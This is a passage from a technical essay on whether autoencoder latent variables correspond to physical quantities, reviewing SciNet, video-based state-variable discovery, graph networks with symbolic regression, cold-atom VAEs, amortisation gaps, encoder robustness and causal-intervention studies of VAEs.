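Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet. Its encoder turns an observation into a few latent variables. Its decoder takes these and a question, also written as numbers, and outputs an answer instead of reconstructing the observation. They trained SciNet with the beta-VAE's objective on triples of observation, question and correct answer, so the latent variables need to keep only the information required to answer the questions.

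One test used a simulated damped pendulum, whose position is

$$x(t)=A_0\,e^{-bt/2m}\cos(\omega t),\qquad \omega^2=\frac{\kappa}{m}-\frac{b^2}{4m^2}.$$

Iten and colleagues fixed the mass $m$ at 1 kg and the amplitude $A_0$ at 1 metre. They varied the spring constant $\kappa$ between 5 and 10 and the damping factor $b$ between 0.5 and 1. Each observation was a list of 50 positions over five seconds, and each question was a time between zero and ten seconds, often after the observations ended. After training on 95,000 examples with three latent variables, SciNet predicted the position with a typical (root mean square) error below 2% of the amplitude.

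Iten and colleagues plotted each latent variable against $\kappa$ and $b$ to find out what it stored. One followed $b$ almost linearly and hardly changed with $\kappa$, another did the reverse, and the third stayed nearly constant. The network could have used the third variable but didn't, which is some evidence that two numbers are enough. But the researchers had varied exactly two numbers, $\kappa$ and $b$, and needed to know both to make the plots.

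We also can't tell from the plots exactly which quantity the second variable stores. At $m=1$, the squared frequency is $\omega^2=\kappa-b^2/4$. Over the range of the data, changing $b$ shifts $\omega^2$ by at most 0.19, while changing $\kappa$ shifts it by 5. A latent variable that stored the squared frequency would therefore look almost the same as one that stored the spring constant. The decoder must approximate the formula for $x(t)$, but nobody extracted a formula from it.

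The information a latent variable stores depends on the output the decoder has to produce. In another SciNet test, a free particle hits a particle fixed to a rotating rod. The observation describes both particles before the collision, and the question includes the free particle's path afterwards. With one latent variable, SciNet predicted the rotating particle's position with an error below 4% of the rod's length. The latent variable tracked the total angular momentum, which is the only fact about the earlier motion that the answer depends on. A different question could therefore have led to a different variable.

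The latent representation of an ordinary autoencoder can also correlate more strongly with a consequence than with its cause. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026) examines autoencoders trained on aerodynamic data, generated using airfoil thickness as one of the parameters. The latent representation correlated more strongly with drag than with thickness. This counts against the autoencoder by the standard of disentanglement, because thickness was the generative factor, but an engineer might still prefer a representation that tracks drag.

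### Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth

SciNet's best-known example concerns the solar system. The network receives two angles, the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth, measured against the fixed stars. It has to predict the same angles for each of the following weeks, 20 at first and 50 later in training. Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations, about 70 years' worth, to match Copernicus's lifetime. They assumed that Earth and Mars move in circles at constant speed.

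They gave the network two latent variables and restricted how these could change. Each week, the model adds a learned constant to each of them:

$$r(t_{i+1})=r(t_i)+c .$$

A decoder then turns the updated values into the two observed angles. The error was below 0.4% of a full circle, or about 1.4 degrees. Iten and colleagues plotted the latent variables against the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, and found that each variable was a linear combination of those two angles.

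The reason is the update rule, which adds the same amount at every step. Seen from the Sun, Earth moves about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7, so both angles fit the rule. The angle of Mars seen from Earth doesn't fit, because it changes unevenly and sometimes runs backwards. But the sum of the two heliocentric angles also advances steadily, by 10.6 degrees a week, as does their difference, by 3.2, so the rule doesn't single out the two angles used in textbooks.

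One of those angles was practically in the data already. The Sun's direction from Earth is Earth's direction from the Sun plus half a turn. What the encoder had to work out was the heliocentric angle of Mars, $\phi_M$. If $\phi_E$ is Earth's angle, $\theta_M$ is the observed direction of Mars, and Mars's orbit is 1.52 times as wide as Earth's, then

$$\phi_M=\theta_M+\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\sin(\phi_E-\theta_M)}{1.52}\right).$$

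With Earth at 0 degrees and Mars observed at 90, this function puts Mars at 49 degrees. Finding a good approximation to it from examples is an achievement, but Iten and colleagues chose the number of latent variables, the circular orbits and the form of the law, and training supplied only the constants. They acknowledge that many systems may have no representation with such a simple rule, and that more complicated rules would then have to be tried in turn.

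Real orbits are ellipses, so a planet speeds up as it nears the Sun and its heliocentric angle doesn't advance at a constant rate. The same rule would then favour the mean anomaly, a distorted version of the angle that does advance steadily.

### How many numbers does a system need?

Iten and colleagues prove that if the correct answers can vary in $n$ independent ways, a smooth decoder needs at least $n$ latent variables to get them all right, for much the same reason that a smooth curve can't fill a square. Without smoothness, a single variable would be enough, because the unlimited digits of one real number can encode all the others. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) warns that an autoencoder with enough layers and parameters could pass its data through a single neuron, giving an illusion of lossless compression.

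The limit also assumes that the network answers perfectly. A trained network may drop a variable that has little effect, as the linear VAE does with directions of low variance, so the count of variables can be too low. The count can also be too high, because an angle may take up two latent variables.

The most direct way to count the factors is to widen the bottleneck until the error stops falling. Iten and colleagues did this for qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. According to quantum theory, describing a pure state of $n$ qubits takes $2\times2^n-2$ real numbers, or two for one qubit and six for two qubits. SciNet received the probabilities of some measurement outcomes and had to predict the probability of another. For one qubit, its error dropped until it had two latent variables, with a slight further gain at three that Iten and colleagues attribute to an angle. For two qubits,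 the error dropped until it had six. When the measurements supplied weren't enough to determine the state, the error stayed high however wide the bottleneck was. This is good evidence for the count, which the procedure didn't require in advance. The individual variables remained unexplained, though, and Iten and colleagues say that the angle makes them hard to interpret.

*Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States* (2025) reports a similar threshold for the Hubbard model, a standard model of interacting electrons, at $L - 1$ latent variables, where $L$ is the system's size. Testing only one width gives less evidence about how many variables are needed. *Uncovering Hidden Leptonic Correlations with Flow Matching and Autoencoders* (2026) found that two latent variables were enough to reconstruct several physical observables accurately, but acknowledges that the number two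 is not itself a finding, because the researchers fixed it.

Another approach is to make the bottleneck wider than necessary and measure how many dimensions the data fill inside it. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) did this with recordings of a real pendulum. Eight latent variables gave more consistent results across training runs than a narrow bottleneck did, and the data still filled only two dimensions. When the researchers coloured a plot of the latent space by the pendulum's angle and then by its angular velocity, both colours changed smoothly. They took this as confirmation that the latent variables held the complete state. That is reasonable for a pendulum, because we know from mechanics that angle and angular velocity describe its state completely. For a less familiar system, a coloured plot is weaker evidence, and the Hubbard study warns that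 colouring its own latent space by the strength of the potential doesn't show which quantities shape that space.

### State variables from video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, tried to count and find the state variables of a moving system from video alone. State variables are the numbers that determine what the system will do next. For a swinging pendulum, these are its angle and angular velocity. A single frame doesn't show velocity, so the input is a pair of successive frames.

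The method trains two autoencoders. The first predicts the next frames through a layer with many more units than the system has state variables. An algorithm by Levina and Bickel then estimates how many dimensions that layer's activations occupy. The second autoencoder compresses those activations to the estimated number of variables.

The estimate relies on counting neighbours. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the number of points within distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^d$. If a point has 10 neighbours within distance 1 and 40 within distance 2, the data look two-dimensional there, because doubling the distance multiplied the count by $4=2^2$. If it had 260 neighbours within distance 2 instead, the estimate would be $\ln 26/\ln 2\approx4.7$. Averaging the estimates over many points generally gives a non-integer.

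A news release from Columbia Engineering (2022), where the researchers worked, and a report by Motherboard give these results:

| Video | Known number of state variables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 |
| Air dancer (an inflatable figure) | unknown | 8 |
| Lava lamp | unknown | 8 |
| Flames in a fireplace | unknown | 24 |

Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, told Columbia Engineering that the team thought 4.7 was "close enough" to the known answer of four, and the researchers went on to examine a set of four variables. Since 4.7 is closer to 5, the choice of four seems to have relied on mechanics as well as the video. A later method in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) rounds to the nearest whole number, which would give 5 here.

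There is no accepted value for the flames to compare the estimate with. The estimate is also harder to make, because in 24 dimensions doubling the distance should multiply the number of neighbours by nearly 17 million. Videos rarely have that many frames, so the method has to use small differences in distance, where noise matters more. The figure of 24 is best read as a rough measure of how complicated the flames look on film.

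The researchers then tried to identify the double pendulum's four variables. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. They compared the other two with velocities, kinetic and potential energies and various combinations, and found no good match. They were confident the set was valid because it led to good predictions. When they restarted the training, they got different variables but the same number of them.

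This is expected if nothing in the training favors one set of variables over another. As with the square's position and size, a network can replace a pendulum's angle and angular velocity with two mixtures of them and predict just as well. It can also transform the mixtures nonlinearly, so that they have no simple correlation with any textbook variable. In *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published alongside the paper, Kramer adds that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to interpret them.

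Columbia Engineering announced the result as the discovery of "alternative physics". The changing variables are weak evidence for that, because mixtures of angle and angular velocity are also an alternative description of a pendulum, without any new physics. There is better evidence that Chen and colleagues could estimate the number of variables in simple systems to within about one. They didn't find an equation of motion. The 2024 method makes the variables change smoothly and learns how fast each one changes in any given state, but the learned rule is still a neural network.

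Another follow-up, *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), explicitly aims for variables that also mean something to people, which suggests that predicting well doesn't ensure this.

### From sparse messages to a force law

A different design, the graph network, can lead to an equation. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks on simulations of four or eight particles that attract, repel or pull on each other like springs. A graph network splits the calculation into two learned functions. The message function takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers, called the message. The network adds up the messages to each particle, and the node function uses the total to predict that particle's acceleration.

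This resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which forces from separate bodies add up and the total determines the acceleration. But with 100 numbers in each message, nothing forces the messages to look like forces. Cranmer and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{average error in acceleration}+0.01\times\text{average L1 norm of a message}.$$

There was also a very small penalty on the weights. They compared this with an unpenalised network, one with a KL penalty, and a bottleneck network whose messages had one component for each of the space's two or three dimensions.

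Their argument for why a short message should be a force is simple. Ignore mass, and suppose that the node function $g$ always gives the right answer. If one neighbour sends message $e_1$ and exerts force $f_1$, and another sends $e_2$ and exerts $f_2$, then

$$g(e_1+e_2)=f_1+f_2=g(e_1)+g(e_2).$$

So $g$ must be linear. If a message has as many components as the force, $g$ can be inverted, and the message is a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotation or a stretch. A longer message can also contain numbers that don't affect the output of $g$.

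To check this, Cranmer and colleagues took the message components that varied most and fitted them with the true forces. An $R^2$ of 1 means that a linear mixture of the true force components accounts for the message completely. These are three of their eight comparisons:

| Simulated force | Messages | Prediction error | $R^2$ with true force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, 2D | Unpenalised | 0.047 | 0.032 |
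| | L1 penalty | 0.045 | 1.000 |
| | Bottleneck | 0.046 | 1.000 |
| Gravity-like ($1/r^2$), 3D | Unpenalised | 4.0 | 0.002 |
| | L1 penalty | 3.4 | 0.977 |
| | Bottleneck | 3.6 | 0.994 |
| Electric charges, 3D | Unpenalised | 1.2 | 0.013 |
| | L1 penalty | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| | Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.980 |

For springs, the networks all predict about equally well, but only the constrained ones have messages that match the force. For charges, the L1 network predicts best of the three, but its main messages are almost unrelated to the force. Good predictions therefore don't show that the values inside a network match the physical quantities. Checking the match required the true forces, which the researchers had because they wrote the simulations.

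The next step was symbolic regression, a search through algebraic expressions for one that fits some data well and is still short. It is hopeless on the raw problem. If each of two nested functions could be any of a billion expressions, searching for both together would mean trying $10^{18}$ pairs. Once a network has learned them as separate functions, there are only two billion candidates to try. The researchers ran the search on the message component that varied most. For springs in two dimensions it returned a formula that, with its terms grouped by direction, reads

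$$\Delta x\left(0.60-\frac{0.60}{r}\right)+\Delta y\left(1.36-\frac{1.37}{r}\right)-0.0025,$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between the particles along each axis and $r$ is the total distance. Apart from the tiny constant and a difference in the last digit, this is

$$(0.60\,\Delta x+1.36\,\Delta y)\,\frac{r-1}{r},$$

one fixed mixture of the two components of a spring force that vanishes at a distance of 1. The simulation used exactly that kind of spring.

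Across eight combinations of force and dimension, the search recovered the law all eight times from the bottleneck network, six times with the L1 penalty, four times with the KL penalty, and never from the unpenalised network. Both L1 failures involved charges. The researchers don't claim to know in general when the search will succeed. Success also depends somewhat on the software. For three-dimensional springs under the KL penalty, they print a wrong formula found with one program, but the case is a success in their tally, which they made with another program.

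This goes further than SciNet because the formula describes a step in the calculation, how two particles determine the message between them. SciNet's plots show what passes through the bottleneck, but not how the decoder uses it. The L1 penalty can't be the whole reason, since the hard bottleneck did even better when the researchers set it to the right width. Dividing the calculation into pairwise messages that are added together matters at least as much, because it leaves functions small enough for a search to handle. But it also makes a substantial physical assumption, that particles interact only in pairs. Iten and colleagues deliberately avoided this assumption because it doesn't hold for every system, and accepted worse performance as a result.

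### A formula nobody had in advance

Cranmer and colleagues then applied the method to a problem without a known answer. Their data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The network had to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is, from the properties of the halo and its neighbours within 50 distance units. (A unit is about three million light years.)

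With the L1 penalty, one of the 100 message components had a standard deviation of about $10^{-2}$, and all the others were below $10^{-8}$. Here the researchers hadn't chosen the number, so the count is a result. Symbolic regression on that component and on the node function gave

$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,d_{ij})^{C_7}},$$

where $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density at halo $i$, the $M$s are masses, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos and the $C$s are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula that the researchers had designed by hand, which uses the halo's own mass and the total mass of its neighbours within 20 units.

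In the new formula, $e_i$ is mostly the mass inside a sphere with a slightly soft edge, and the hand-designed formula has a sphere too. Because the fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, doubling the distance multiplies the term $(C_6d_{ij})^{C_7}$ by more than a million, so neighbours count fully up to a certain distance and hardly at all beyond it. Since the researchers also used a radius of 20 units to smooth the density, part of the formula may describe how they defined the quantity to be predicted. They say some of the formula's other features are harder to explain.

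The best evidence for the formula is a test on halos excluded from training. The researchers removed the densest 20% of halos, repeated the whole procedure, and got a formula of the same form. On the training halos, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the removed halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's to 0.089. The formula therefore captures a regularity that extends beyond its training data, and does so better than the network it came from. It is less clear whether the formula is a law, since it has seven fitted constants and describes one simulated universe.

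### One variable from a cold gas

Most of these data came from simulations, but *Learning Minimal Representations of Many-Body Physics from Snapshots of a Quantum Simulator* (Møller, Fernández-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a VAE trained on laboratory measurements of two long, thin clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. Atoms can tunnel between the clouds, which tends to keep their quantum phases equal, while heat makes them differ. Each run gives one noisy curve of the phase difference at 35 points along the clouds. The dataset has about 1,000 curves for each of several tunnelling strengths.

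The decoder predicts each step of a curve from the points before it and from the latent variables. It doesn't have to reproduce a particular random curve, so the latent variables only need to describe the type of curve. The model started with six latent variables, but across 20 training runs it consistently ended up using only one. The researchers hadn't fixed this number, but they had reason to expect it because they had varied one control, and in the sine-Gordon model, the accepted theory of this system, one number $Q$ governs the phase statistics in equilibrium.

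In the theory, this holds only when lengths are measured in units that depend on temperature and density. Both drifted from run to run, while the camera's pixels have a fixed size, so a second quantity was probably varying too. If so, a count of one reflects how many numbers were worth encoding from 35 noisy points, which may be fewer than the number that varied.

To interpret the surviving latent variable, Møller and colleagues set it to a series of values and generated many curves at each one. They measured how closely the two phases stayed together, and this changed with the latent variable much as theory predicts it should change with $Q$, apart from sign and scale. The generated curves also tended to return towards equal phases, as expected. In the ideal theory the random part of each step doesn't depend on the phase, but in the generated curves it did. The researchers attribute this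 to the camera's limited resolution, and simulations of the blurring roughly reproduced the effect. The model had therefore learned the camera's effects along with the behaviour of the gas, and the researchers needed the existing theory to separate the two.

They then used the trained encoder on clouds cooled ten times faster, which were not in its training data. When the tunnelling was strong, the latent values split into two groups. One group resembled the slowly cooled clouds. The other contained solitons, places where the phase difference winds through a full turn and gets stuck. Physicists already knew that fast cooling could produce solitons. Møller and colleagues also report unusual behaviour after a sudden change to the system that standard correlation methods had missed, which would be more novel. In such cases the encoder can only place a curve on a scale learned from clouds in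 equilibrium. An unusual value shows that something is different, but a physicist has to go back to the curves to find out what.

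## What do the factors leave hidden about how the encoder works?

Even when we know what a latent variable stands for, as the physicists did with the cold atoms, we may not know how the encoder computes it. For example, one latent variable in the squares network might track the square's rotation, while the million weights that compute it from the pixels remain unexplained.

Latent traversals test only the decoder, so they can't show how the encoder works. Plotting a latent variable against a known factor, as Iten and colleagues did for the pendulum, tests the encoder, but only its output on the plotted inputs.

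### Two ways to measure an angle

Two encoders that measure a square's size in different ways can agree on every clean square, and the same can happen with angles. Take images of a thin white bar through the centre, at an angle between 10 and 80 degrees. One encoder finds the lit pixel in the right-hand half that is farthest from the centre, and returns its direction. Another uses every lit pixel. With $x$ and $y$ measured from the centre, it computes

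$$\text{angle}=\tfrac12\arctan\frac{2\sum xy}{\sum x^2-\sum y^2},$$

which is the direction in which the lit pixels spread most (taking the arctangent between 0 and 180 degrees).

Suppose a bar at 45 degrees has white pixels at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and their opposites (−1, −1), (−2, −2), (−3, −3). All three sums are 28, and both encoders return 45 degrees. They return the same angle for every clean bar, apart from rounding to the pixel grid. If we add a stray white pixel at (5, 0), the first encoder returns 0 degrees because that pixel is farther from the center than the ends of the bar. The second returns 33 degrees because $\sum x^2$ rises to 53 and the other sums stay the same.

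Training leaves many of the encoder's weights undetermined. If no square in the training images touches the edge, the 252 edge pixels are always black. Each feeds 256 units, so 64,512 weights in the first layer have no effect on the training loss. Unless a separate penalty shrinks them, these weights keep their random starting values, which affect the network's output when an image has a lit pixel at the edge.

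Knowing the decoder helps establish what the encoder should output, but it does not distinguish between the two bar encoders. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves that, as the decoder's noise variance approaches zero, the best encoder's mean for an image approaches the latent value from which the decoder would draw that image. Both bar encoders satisfy this for clean bars. The result does not determine what an encoder should output when the stray pixel is present, because a decoder that draws only clean bars has no latent value that produces that pixel. The result also concerns the best possible encoder, and trained encoders fall short of it.

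### The amortisation gap

Without an encoder, we could fix the decoder and adjust each image's latent means and variances until the ELBO stopped rising, but this is slow. It is faster to train a single encoder that estimates these values for every image, which statisticians call amortised inference.

Let $q$ be the encoder's distribution for an image, and $q^*$ the best distribution of the same form for that image alone. The distance between the ELBO and the quantity it bounds then splits into two parts:

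$$\log p(x)-\text{ELBO}(q)=\underbrace{\log p(x)-\text{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\text{ELBO}(q^*)-\text{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{amortisation gap}} .$$

The approximation gap exists because the exact answer usually isn't an independent Gaussian. The amortisation gap is the encoder's own shortfall.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both on training images. They optimised the means and variances separately for 1,000 images from each of two collections and 100 from a third, and estimated $\log p(x)$ with slower sampling methods. The gaps are in nats:

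| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Amortisation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Photographs (CIFAR, each colour on or off) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

To see how large these errors are, suppose the exact distribution for one latent variable is Gaussian with variance $d$, and the encoder's distribution has the right variance but a mean that is off by $\delta$. The gap is then $\delta^2/2d$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 1.34 nats means an error of about 0.16, which would hardly show on a plot from −3 to 3. For the photographs, 37.47 nats spread evenly over 50 latent variables would mean an error of about 1.2 standard deviations in each. These encoders could therefore track the factors well even though they don't invert the decoder exactly. The averages hide some larger errors.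 In a model with only two latent variables, Cremer and colleagues show a digit for which the encoder's distribution barely overlaps the exact one.

Enlarging each hidden layer of the encoder from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortisation gap somewhat, to 1.11 for digits and 3.09 for clothing. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates out a third part of the shortfall, the optimisation gap, which remains when training hasn't found the best weights for a given encoder. The figures of Cremer and colleagues include this part, so better training might have removed some of the shortfall.

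The decoder also adapts to the encoder. Cremer and colleagues found that training with a simple Gaussian encoder produced decoders whose exact posteriors were closer to that simple form. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) describes a toy model in which a Gaussian encoder restricts the decoder to a mostly linear function of the latent variable. A tidy traversal may therefore partly reflect the encoder's limits as well as the data.

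A second network can reduce the gap by adjusting the encoder for each input. Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) did this in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* and got more accurate encodings on synthetic data with known exact answers. But the adjustments differ from image to image, so a person no longer has a single fixed computation to study.

The same gap occurs outside VAEs. A sparse autoencoder describes each input with a few active units out of many, and its encoder is usually a single linear map followed by a simple non-linearity. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that such an encoder can miss a better sparse description available to the same decoder.

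### Encoding the model's own pictures

We can test an encoder without knowing the true factors by choosing latent values, decoding them into a picture, and encoding that picture again. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary VAEs don't reliably recover the original values. When the researchers repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the picture drifted.

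Even with a perfect encoder, a latent value normally changes when it is decoded and encoded again. In the linear VAE from earlier, for data with variance 9, the decoder multiplies the latent variable by 2.83 and the encoder multiplies the result by 0.31. A latent value of 1 therefore comes back as 0.89 on average, with a noise variance of 0.21. If the starting values have variance 1, the noise offsets the shrinkage and the returned values have variance $0.89^2+0.21\approx1$, so repeating the cycle doesn't change their overall distribution.

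A deep encoder is not guaranteed to map a picture made by the decoder back to the latent value that produced it. Cemgil and colleagues explain that the training objective controls the encoder only at the training images, and most of the decoder's pictures are not among them. Even the lowest possible training loss would not force the encoder to handle those pictures correctly. Their remedy, the AVAE, also passes the decoder's pictures through the encoder during training and penalises the encoder for returning a different latent value.

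### Small changes to the pixels

An encoder that uses every pixel can respond strongly to changes that a person would barely notice. Suppose a latent variable is a weighted sum of 4,096 pixels, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the sum by 0.001. Changing every pixel by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the sum, moves it by 4.1, which is enough to push the latent value of an average image outside the prior's usual range. If the direction of each change were random, the sum would typically move by about 0.06.

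*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) finds that a VAE is better protected from deliberate changes of this kind when its encoder's outputs change little with the pixels and when the encoder variance is large, since a shift in the mean matters less when there is more noise around it. Disentangling methods affect both properties and make the VAE more robust.

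Cemgil and colleagues tested real encoders with 64 latent variables. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to read the digit from the latent means. They then altered each image by at most 0.1 or 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to try to change the classifier's answer. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier still got right. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

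| Training | No change | Up to 0.1 | Up to 0.2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 12.44 |
| Same decoder, encoder retrained on its pictures | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 12.44 |
| AVAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 15.46 |
| Encoder trained against such attacks | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 11.72 |

The first two models share a decoder, so any traversal from the same starting values looks identical in both. But their encoders behave very differently. In the first model, 5.8% of answers survive changes of up to 0.1, compared with 72.8% in the second. This is direct evidence that we can't learn how an encoder works by varying the latent variables.

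The classifier's accuracy on colour also fell for the plain VAE, from 100% to 19.9%. If the encoder averaged the colour over a fixed set of pixels, that average could shift by at most 0.1 in each channel. Unless the colour classes are very close together, the plain VAE must be extracting colour in some other way.

On photographs of faces, the plain VAE kept almost none of its answers. The AVAE remedy worked unevenly, keeping 68.9% of its answers about eyeglasses but only 3.6% of those about smiling. It also generated slightly worse images.

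These changes were designed to mislead the encoder, so they don't show that it fails on ordinary images. But other changes can also shift the latent variables. *Consistency Regularization for Variational Auto-Encoders* (Sinha and Dieng, 2021) reports that a VAE's encoder gives different latent values to an image and to an altered version with the same meaning. The paper adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images. A person must decide which alterations preserve the meaning. Moving a handwritten 7 slightly to the left does, but moving a square in dSprites changes its position, which the encoder is supposed to track.

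### Tracing the computation layer by layer

Tests like the stray pixel can rule out a proposed method, but they don't give us one to propose. For that we have to look at the layers between the pixels and the latent variables. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six kinds of VAE on five image collections with three random seeds, which makes 90 runs. Besides the plain VAE, the beta-VAE, FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, they used DIP-VAE-II, which penalises covariance between latent variables, and VQ-VAE, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entries in a learned codebook. (They set all the weights in beta-TCVAE to 1, which gives it the same objective as the plain VAE, so there were really five.)

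Apart from VQ-VAE's codebook, the encoders had three convolutional layers and a final linear step. The layer sizes imply about 328,000 weights for single-channel images, and each latent mean is a weighted sum of 8,192 activations. Roy and colleagues intervened on the networks in four ways:

| Intervention | What they change | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Input change | One factor of an image, such as its size | Which activations and latent variables respond |
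| Latent change | One latent variable, from −3 to 3 | The change in the reconstruction |
| Activation patching | One unit's activation, copied from a run on another image | The change in the reconstruction |
| Mediation analysis | One component's activations, copied from a run on the altered image | The share of the alteration's effect that this reproduces |

Suppose making a square bigger raises a latent variable from 0.5 to 1.5. If copying just one component's activations from the bigger square raises the variable to 0.9, that component mediates 40% of the effect.

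They also define three scores. Causal effect strength (CES) measures how much the output changes when latent variable $i$ takes a new value:

$$\mathrm{CES}(i)=\mathbb E\,\big\|D(z)-D(\tilde z_i)\big\|^2,$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $\tilde z_i$ is the altered list of latent values. Intervention specificity is high when the change falls on few pixels. Both describe the decoder. Circuit modularity compares the activation changes that different factors cause in one layer, and equals 1 minus their average correlation, so it is high when different factors affect different units.

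On coloured three-dimensional shapes, modularity was near zero in the encoder's convolutional layers but reached 0.46 in the latent layer for the plain VAE and 0.80 for DIP-VAE-II. Roy and colleagues conclude that the early layers extract features shared by all the factors, and that the factors separate only in the final linear step. If so, there may be no group of early units that handles rotation alone. But the modularity score is doubtful, because on dSprites the beta-VAE had the lowest latent-layer modularity of the six models (0.001) even though it was the best disentangled by the DCI score (0.305, against 0.100 for the plain VAE).

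The mediation results are also hard to interpret. For shape in dSprites, the beta-VAE's three convolutional layers had mediation strengths of 0.139, 0.120 and 0.001, with nearly the same values for the other factors. Roy and colleagues take the third value to mean that the third layer adds little. But everything that reaches the latent variables has to pass through that layer, so copying all of it would reproduce the whole effect. The value must be low because they copied only part of the layer or because of how they scaled the effect. Another of their tables lists mediation strengths between 191 and 588, which are too large to be shares of an effect.

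Other conclusions also depend on the choice of measure. When the researchers classified units by their effect on the output, every unit seemed to respond to a single factor. In their preliminary study, which used changes in activation, only 27–59% did. On dSprites, VQ-VAE reconstructed images best but had almost no causal effect strength, because its codebook absorbs small changes to the latent values. A weak response to an intervention therefore doesn't prove that a latent variable is unused. The study's main result, that better disentangled models have weaker causal effects, was statistically significant on two of the four collections where the researchers could test it, although they claim it for all five in their conclusion.

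Activation patching can identify individual units that matter, but the study has no summary score for it. Even a complete list of influential units would not show how the encoder computes its answer. Suppose patching showed that one unit in a bar encoder carries most of the effect of rotation. The unit might hold the height of the bar's end or $\sum y^2$, since both rise as the bar turns upright. To know the algorithm, we would need to know what the unit computes from the pixels and how later layers use it, well enough to predict the answer for the bar with the stray pixel before running the network.

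### The same measures on tables

In their second study, *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) revised these measures and applied them to tabular data. They trained five kinds of VAE in 75 runs on dSprites and four tabular datasets on income, credit, bank marketing and wine. The encoders had three fully connected hidden layers.

This time they measured mediation by freezing a layer at its activations for the original input and then changing the input. The mediated share was close to 1 for every layer, every group of columns and every model. They explain that freezing any layer in a chain blocks the signal completely, so the result can't show where the computation happens. Activation patching gave nearly the same result at every layer for a similar reason. They suggest that convolutional encoders avoid the problem because of their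 spatial structure, but the encoders in the first study were also simple chains of layers. An encoder with parallel paths would make the comparison more meaningful.

They also revised the measure of causal effect strength. Moving every latent variable between −3 and 3 can take some far outside their usual range, and they calculate that this would exaggerate the effect tenfold for a variable with a spread of 0.1. The new version measures the range in units of the variable's own spread, defined as the larger of the spread of its means and the encoder's typical noise. The correction may matter less than they suggest, because in Asperti's dense networks the variances of the means and the noise added up to almost 1. The larger spread would then be at least 0.71, and the exaggeration at most about 40%.

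On the income data, the beta-VAE's causal effect strength was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the plain VAE, and its reconstruction error was about twice as large (0.951 compared with 0.477). This looks like posterior collapse caused by too heavy a KL penalty. Across all 75 models, causal effect strength had a correlation of −0.886 with reconstruction error, so it mostly measures how much information gets through the bottleneck.

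The researchers now defined modularity differently, and it averaged 0.092 on the tables and 0.125 on dSprites. The average was about a quarter lower on the tables, although the abstract reports that it was half as high. Across all the models, meaningful groups of columns or pixels scored 0.099 and random groups 0.080, so most of the score did not depend on how the researchers grouped the inputs.

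One result does describe the encoders directly. When Roy and colleagues changed a group of columns by 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations, the average shift in the latent variables grew almost in proportion ($R^2$ above 0.96), as it would if the encoders were weighted sums. This is a reason to ask whether a table needs a deep encoder, although three points on an average don't prove that the encoders are nearly linear.

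### Writing the encoder as a short sum

The direct remedy is to choose an encoder that a person can read. *Sparse Encoding for More-Interpretable Feature-Selecting Representations in Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Chang, Han and colleagues, 2020) does this for tables of counts. Its starting point is Poisson matrix factorisation, which uses a sparse decoder to predict each count from a few non-negative latent variables. A sparse decoder can still need a dense encoder, as the earlier example with five measurements showed. Chang and colleagues say that researchers often overlook this and read the decoder's table as if it showed which features determine each factor.

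Their model makes the encoder explicit. With the simplest choice of functions, latent variable $k$ for one record is

$$z_k=\sum_i \alpha_{ik}\,\frac{y_i}{\eta_i},$$

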